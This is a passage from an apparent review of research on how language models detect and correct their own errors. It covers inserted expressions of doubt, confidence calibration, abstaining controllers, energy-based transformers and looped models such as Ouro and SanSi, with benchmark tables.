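*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) offers an explanation of how voiced doubt could help. It distinguishes corrections that follow a visible error, such as a contradiction, from those that begin with doubt alone. Many wrong solutions never produce a contradiction, because each step follows plausibly from the last, so nothing prompts a model to stop if it reacts only to visible errors. If the model writes "Wait, is that correct?", a check becomes a natural continuation.

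In maths traces, four reasoning models each made 622 to 755 successful corrections, while six models without reasoning training each made 10 to 44. Doubt alone prompted 22% to 35% of the reasoning models' corrections. These counts include only corrections that ended in a right answer, so they don't measure how often correction fails.

Kim and colleagues' intervention experiment is more informative. They took failed solutions by Qwen3 8B and 14B base models, cut them at various points, and let the models continue with or without a short expression of doubt. Adding doubt fixed about 15% of the failures, even though it gave no hint about what was wrong. When only the last tenth of the solution was missing, continuing without the added doubt fixed almost none. But the experiment used only failed solutions, so it didn't measure how many correct ones the same words would spoil. In Theron's experiment,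 that loss was large for some models.

On average, only 24% of the reasoning models' corrections that began with doubt alone occurred in traces that were wrong. By the precision rule for inserted doubt, doubts this imprecise help on average only if a well-placed doubt helps about three times as much as a misplaced one hurts. Reasoning models may well meet this condition, because a misplaced doubt often leads only to a recheck that confirms the step.

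Preventing models from expressing doubt seems to hurt their performance. Blocking nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", lowered the scores of two distilled reasoning models by around 10%. In another test, the researchers trained models on 800 correct solutions that the models had written when told not to express doubt. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, down from 24. This drop probably overstates the importance of doubt, because the models were trained only on problems they could solve without expressing it, which are likely to be easier and to need shorter traces.

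Models can also learn this habit quickly. Training on 800 solutions that used "Wait" an average of 77 times each raised the AIME scores of three base models, by up to a factor of 2.6, but made other models of similar size much worse. The models that improved had already assigned a reasonable probability to words like "Wait" at those points before training. This fits the hybrid of Venhoff and colleagues, in which a base model already had useful reasoning behaviours but relied on a trained model to time them.

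Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough to reach the answer, but it assumes most of its conclusion. One premise is that every expression of doubt reduces uncertainty by at least a fixed amount while much uncertainty remains. They also define uncertainty by the model's own predictions, and a model can become completely certain of a wrong answer. Their experiments support their account better than the proof does.

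### Can reasoning training make self-assessment worse?

A survey by Liu and colleagues describes a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning traces improved performance but made it harder for models to judge their own answers. Training smaller models on the traces of larger ones also weakened their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that, by the time a model rates its answer, its context contains a long argument for that answer.

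Lee and Lee's results suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning on stated confidence depends on the subject. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths raised the AUROC of Qwen3 8B's stated confidence from 0.51 to 0.66 on maths, but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.55 outside maths. Qwen2.5 7B's AUROC fell both on maths and outside it. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models. This doesn't contradict Lee and Lee's results, because calibration can improve while discrimination, which AUROC measures, gets worse. Michael and colleagues also compared finished products from several companies, whose training differed in many ways besides reasoning.

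### Adding a control process to a trained model

A model that states its confidence more accurately should also be easier to control. Damani and colleagues tested this by sampling several answers from their trained model and weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, the weighted vote was more accurate than either a majority vote or the single most confident answer. They did not run the same weighted vote on a model trained with the ordinary reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on the calibration reward.

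Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler controller on four leading reasoning models of 2025. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. The controller returns the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. The table shows each model's results without and with the controller. The net score counts 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the prompt explains this scoring.

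| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Net score, scoring explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The controller removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model, but it used three calls per question instead of one. Reasoning training had clearly not made it redundant. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it in all four cases.

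Explaining the scoring also helped without the controller. It raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so one added instruction made these models act on some of their doubt. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, however, the instruction was not enough. All four models scored below zero without the controller and would have done better to decline every question.

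## Does reliable self-regulation require a new architecture?

No experiment has shown that reliable self-regulation requires a new architecture. One argument holds that a model with frozen weights cannot, in principle, regulate itself, but it works only if the system is defined to exclude the text the model writes and any controller around it. Several groups have built models that score or refine their own predictions as part of the computation. These models do well for their size, but they are small, and nobody has shown that they judge or correct their answers better than a large transformer with an added control process.

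### Uncertainty that describes and uncertainty that regulates

LeCun's case for a redesign rests on errors compounding from token to token. Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, makes a different argument, which he revised substantially in November 2026. He distinguishes descriptive uncertainty, which carries information about a system's errors, from regulatory uncertainty, which changes the system's state or the energy it uses. This is close to the distinction between monitoring and control.

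Let $U_t$ be a measure of uncertainty such as token entropy, $\varepsilon_t$ the error, and $\Delta S_{t+1}$ the next change in the system's state. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and positive if knowing one tells you something about the other. Uncertainty is descriptive if

$$I(U_t;\varepsilon_t) > 0,$$

and regulatory if

$$I(U_t;\Delta S_{t+1}) > 0$$

or if it affects the energy cost. Gamal Eldin defines a transformer's state as its weights plus any persistent memory. His proof that entropy is not regulatory in a frozen transformer has four steps:

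1. With fixed weights $\theta$ and a fixed sampling temperature, the text so far completely determines the next-token probabilities, and therefore the token entropy $H_t$.
2. Nothing updates the weights while the model is in use, so $\Delta\theta = 0$ whatever the entropy is.
3. A quantity that never varies carries no information about anything else, so $I(H_t;\Delta\theta) = 0$.
4. The number of operations per token depends on the architecture and the length of the text, so a wrong token costs as much energy as a right one.

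The proof is sound, but its conclusion nearly restates the definition of frozen weights. As Gamal Eldin points out, it would also hold for a frozen model with perfect calibration. An earlier version of the paper wrongly concluded from the proof that entropy is uninformative, and the revision withdraws that claim with a counterexample. An even split between two tokens takes no more computation than a 99-to-1 split but has far higher entropy, and even splits could occur mainly on hard questions.

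### Flat averages

Gamal Eldin also measured entropy on 1,000 maths problems at each of three levels of difficulty, using GPT-4o-mini (a nat, the unit in the table, is about 1.44 bits):

| Problems | Accuracy | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.0% | 0.172 nats |
| MATH, level 3 | 81.9% | 0.167 nats |
| MATH, level 5 | 61.8% | 0.186 nats |

Accuracy fell by 33 points while average entropy barely changed. Three Llama models showed a similar pattern on 18 mostly physics problems. The 70-billion-parameter model solved all six textbook problems but only one of the six strangest, while its average entropy stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 nats.

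"Flat" is a generous description, though, because Gamal Eldin decided in advance to count any range below 0.10 nats as flat. The 70B model's average could have doubled and still counted as flat. Averaging over every token also dilutes any signal concentrated in the few tokens that matter. He acknowledges that six problems per group are too few to establish that the averages are equal for the two smaller Llama models.

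Even exactly equal averages would be weak evidence about individual answers. Suppose that on the easy problems, the 95% of answers that are right have an entropy of 0.16 and the wrong ones 0.40. On the hard problems, the 62% that are right have an entropy of 0.10 and the wrong ones 0.29. Both groups average 0.17, yet a controller that rechecked every answer with an entropy above 0.25 would recheck all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Gamal Eldin says an analysis of individual answers is in progress. The experiments on smaller models suggest that it will show a modest signal.

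### What counts as the system?

The proof is about weights, but a language model also conditions on the text it has written. Suppose a controller adds "Wait, is that correct?" whenever entropy crosses a threshold, which happens at 20% of steps. The weights don't change, so entropy carries no information about changes to them. But entropy fully determines whether the words are added, so it carries 0.72 bits of information about that change to the text. The experiments with inserted doubt found that such words can alter the final answer.

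If the system includes the text and the controller, its uncertainty is regulatory. The epistemic memory that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would also meet Gamal Eldin's definition of persistent memory. He accepts that a filter that reads entropy may be useful, but he calls the regulation external. He treats reasoning models, which backtrack without a controller, as a boundary case that his framework does not resolve.

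The wider boundary is more useful for assessing reliability. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without changing its own wiring, and most people would still call that regulation. A doctor who uses a dosing system needs the whole system to stop when the kidney result is missing, whichever part stops it.

The energy condition is harder to defend. A controller that retries doubtful answers makes the system use more energy when its error signal is high, which meets the condition as Gamal Eldin writes it. He replies that such a system only performs more operations, each using the same amount of energy. But by his own account, training on digital hardware also fails this stricter test, since a large weight update uses no more energy than a small one. Models learn from their errors through training, so a system evidently doesn't need its energy use to depend on error to be able to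 respond to error.

Regulatory uncertainty also would not guarantee better answers. A model that updated its weights to reinforce every answer it was sure of would meet the definition, but it would also reinforce its confident mistakes. Gamal Eldin suggests hardware that keeps learning from prediction errors during use. That would satisfy his condition on state changes, but someone would still have to show that the changes were improvements.

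Even the line between text and weights is partly a matter of description. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding text to a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block's output as a particular change to its weights. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix after the attention layer. If the attention layer's output is $a$ without the extra text and $a + \delta$ with it, the equivalent change is

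$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

because $(W+\Delta W)\,a = W(a+\delta)$. For example, let $W$ leave every vector unchanged, and let the words "Wait, is that correct?" move $a$ from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. A matrix $W + \Delta W$ that copies the first number into the second place would produce $(1,1)$ without those words. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text and to more realistic blocks.

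New text can change a frozen model's output in the same way that new weights would, so it matters less that the model's weights stay the same. The computer never performs the equivalent weight change, which differs from token to token. The equation for this change also holds for a model with random weights, so it isn't evidence of useful learning.

Kim and colleagues argue that a model's doubt doesn't affect later text until the model writes it down, because each new token depends only on the tokens before it. That seems too strong, since computation at later positions also uses the hidden states at earlier ones, as the newline experiment with Gemma 3 showed.

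### Planck and the cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda (August 2026) extended the energy argument to scientific discovery in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*. Their example is Max Planck. In 1900, classical theory implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy, and Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ a new constant. They argue that deduction could not have produced this assumption, because valid deduction from the classical premises led to the infinity. They also argue that induction could not have produced it, because a formula without such units already fitted the data.

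They conclude that a system can generate a truly new axiom only if some internal cost rises with its error:

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{cost}}}{\partial \varepsilon} > 0.$$

Frozen transformers don't meet this condition, so on this account they can't make such a leap.

Balani and Panda use "cost" in two senses. In their historical example, it means Planck's years of failed attempts and the professional isolation of Ludwig Boltzmann, whose methods he borrowed. In the other sense, it means the energy used per computation, which they concede the history doesn't measure in Planck's case. They also define error as distance from the true answer, which no system knows while it is answering. Gamal Eldin's November revision dropped that definition for this reason. It also dropped the claim, which Balani and Panda repeat, that entropy is independent of whether a question is unfamiliar.

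Balani and Panda propose two tests that require a machine meeting their condition, but they ran neither. The machine's cost signal should follow its accuracy as tasks get harder, and its hypotheses should deteriorate less than a transformer's as problems become more complex.

### Refining a prediction by lowering its energy

A more practical argument is that a model might regulate itself better if the ability were part of its design. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a 2026 position paper, criticizes temperature scaling and conformal prediction for adding calibration from outside when a model trained on quantitative records could have it natively. Experiments are needed to determine whether built-in calibration would be any better.

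Energy-based transformers build in a form of checking. The model takes the text so far, $x$, and a candidate prediction, $\hat y$, and returns a single number, the energy $E_\theta(x,\hat y)$. Low energy means that the candidate fits the text well. The model starts from a random candidate and improves it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the candidate in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

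$$\hat y_{i+1} = \hat y_i - \alpha\,\nabla_{\hat y}E_\theta(x,\hat y_i).$$

Suppose the candidate is one number and the energy is $(\hat y - 3)^2$. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.25, a candidate that starts at 0 moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.63, and its energy falls from 9 to 2.25, then 0.56, then 0.14. The model can stop when the energy levels off, or start from several random candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy. But the energy function is learned, so if training put its lowest point at 4 when the right answer is 3, the same procedure would settle on 4.

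Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained such models with up to 800 million parameters. As they increased the training data and other resources, performance improved up to 35% faster than with Transformer++, a strong standard recipe. With extra computation at inference time, the models predicted unfamiliar text up to 29% better, while the standard transformer gained nothing from extra passes over the same token.

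That comparison leaves out the usual way for a transformer to use more computation, which is to write out more reasoning steps. Gladstone and colleagues' models were too small to benefit from this. On GSM8K, the energy-based model had a perplexity of 43.3 and the standard one 49.6. A perplexity of 43 means that a model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between 43 equally likely ones, so neither model was close to solving the problems reliably.

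In example sentences, energy was low for words like "the" and high for words like "fox". As an error signal, energy has the same weakness as token entropy. Gladstone and colleagues did not test whether high energy predicts wrong answers.

In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined energy descent with ordinary token prediction in models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. After training on the same text, their largest model averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8% for a GPT-style model. They did not match the amount of computation or test calibration, and each prediction used only one refinement step. Training requires gradients of gradients, which current software can't easily divide between processors, so the whole model has to fit on one.

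### Energy-based reasoners

Recursive models repeatedly apply one small network to an internal draft of a solution. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (27 million parameters) and the Tiny Recursive Model (about 5 to 7 million), one part of the internal state serves as a scratchpad and another holds the current solution. The network updates the scratchpad several times for each update of the solution, and a trained output determines when to stop. The hierarchical model sometimes gets stuck on a wrong solution, a problem much like a language model's stable but wrong answers.

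*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, November 2026) uses energy descent to update the draft. The model follows the slope of the energy to improve the draft, stops when the slope is nearly flat, and ranks separate attempts by their energy. One learned function therefore does what GUARD and the metacognitive harness divide among triggers, prompts, classifiers and judges.

A model with 1.8 million parameters, trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and rearranged copies of them, solved 99.4% of 422,786 new puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 87.4% for the Tiny Recursive Model. Choosing the lowest-energy solution from five attempts raised the score to 99.9%, while the best earlier method needed 128 attempts to reach 99.8%. Stopping when the slope was nearly flat cut computation by a factor of 11 without lowering accuracy. On mazes, the model scored 87.4%. This was 0.4 points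 above the best earlier result, a smaller difference than the variation between the model's own training runs.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of a slightly simpler version:

| Version, tested on Sudoku | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based reasoner | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Network learns its updates directly, without an energy | 60.1% | 76.6% |
| No training to settle only on right solutions | 45.3% | 63.1% |
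| A trained halting output in place of that training | 92.4% | 95.6% |

The energy clearly matters, but so does training the model to settle only on correct solutions. That training uses the correct answers, as training a probe does, so the architecture alone did not give the model its ability to tell reliably when to stop.

Sudoku also suits this method unusually well because every puzzle has exactly one solution and a few lines of code can check a finished board perfectly. A controller would therefore hardly need the model's own assessment of its answer. Each model learned a single type of puzzle. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the approach works for larger models and for reasoning in language.

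### Running the same layers again

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, bring variable computation to language. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a family called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. An Ouro model passes its hidden states through the same stack of transformer layers up to four times before it predicts a token. After each loop, an exit gate estimates the probability $\lambda_t$ that it should stop there. The model stops at the first loop $n$ where the cumulative probability reaches a threshold $q$:

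$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_t)\;\ge\; q.$$

With gate values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the cumulative probability is 20%, then 44%, then 72%. A threshold of 50% therefore stops the model after three loops.

In the last stage of its training, the gate learns to continue when another loop would noticeably improve the next-token prediction. This is arguably a better criterion for a controller than whether the prediction is wrong, because a controller also has to estimate whether another attempt would help. But the criterion applies only to a single token, not to the argument that the token belongs to.

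Looped Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Looping didn't increase how many facts a model could store per parameter, but it made the model better at combining them. A looped model might do better on questions that involve several steps, but it can't recall a drug interaction it never learned.

### Does looping improve self-assessment?

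Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) came closest to a direct test in *SanSi*. They adapted the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model to choose between listed options without writing any reasoning, and recorded its probabilities after each of eight loops. They compared it with ordinary single-pass transformers trained on the same 12,800 examples. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for distinguishing questions with enough evidence from those missing key evidence.

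| Model | Relative computing time | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, one pass | 1.1 | 58.4% | 0.069 | 0.77 |
| SanSi, after 1 loop | 1.0 | 58.4% | 0.105 | 0.84 |
| SanSi, after 3 loops | 2.9 | 70.4% | 0.082 | 0.92 |
| SanSi, after 8 loops | 7.7 | 72.0% | 0.093 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, one pass | 2.4 | 73.8% | 0.113 | 0.95 |

Looping made the model much more accurate and better at detecting missing evidence, which would be valuable in a case like the enoxaparin dose. But it barely helped the model detect its own errors. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose only from 0.760 to 0.795. Average confidence rose by about 10 points for right answers and 9 points for wrong ones. About a fifth of the remaining errors had at least 90% confidence, so most practical thresholds would let them through. The least accurate model in the table,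 an ordinary transformer, had the lowest calibration error.

The loops also show a kind of self-correction without words. Between the first loop and the eighth, 21.0% of the answers to answerable questions changed from wrong to right, and 7.3% changed from right to wrong. Those figures imply that the model fixed about half of its wrong answers and spoiled about one in eight of its right ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 80%. From the fifth loop on, the model spoiled about as many answers as it fixed. Running it for 16 loops, twice as many as in training, lowered accuracy to 70.1%. Extra internal computation can therefore spoil right answers, as written revision can, although the comparison is imperfect because the answer after one loop is more like an unfinished thought than a considered first attempt.

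A late change of answer is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong. Answers that never changed were right 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those that changed at the eighth loop. But the model's confidence was already much lower for answers that changed late, so the timing might give a controller little extra information.

Gan and colleagues also tested SanSi and Qwen3.5 4B on chains of statements in which each person says that another is lying or telling the truth. On chains longer than any in training, SanSi was right 72.6% of the time, while Qwen was at chance. But Qwen had to answer in one pass. A transformer that can write out its steps could work through the chain one person at a time, and the experiment doesn't show whether SanSi would do better than that.

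### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared a new architecture with a large transformer that could write a reasoning trace and had a controller to check it. A fair test would give both systems the same training data and total computation, then compare how well they detect errors, how many wrong answers they correct, and how many right answers they spoil. No such figures have been published for the energy-based language models. SanSi's figures have been published, but only for small models that choose between listed options. There is strong evidence that energy-based reasoners can detect their own errors, but it comes from puzzles with mechanical rules.

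Choosing one of these alternatives also doesn't always mean abandoning the transformer, because many of them are modified transformers. Ouro reuses ordinary transformer layers, and energy-based transformers and reasoners use a transformer to calculate the energy. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and Saha, 2025) modifies the GPT design so that inference becomes an exploration of an energy landscape. It cites an earlier model, the Energy Transformer, that is both a transformer and an energy-based model.

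Other designs build the controller into the model. *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that uses its own uncertainty to regulate its training and to determine when to intervene more strongly. The paper demonstrates this on next-token prediction, using frozen GPT-2 embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), and does not test long reasoning.

A new architecture could also have an outside controller, which could monitor the energy of a prediction, or the loop at which an answer settled, alongside token entropy. SanSi already benefits from simple processing of this kind. Averaging its probabilities over all eight loops, with no further training, cut its calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044 and barely changed its accuracy.
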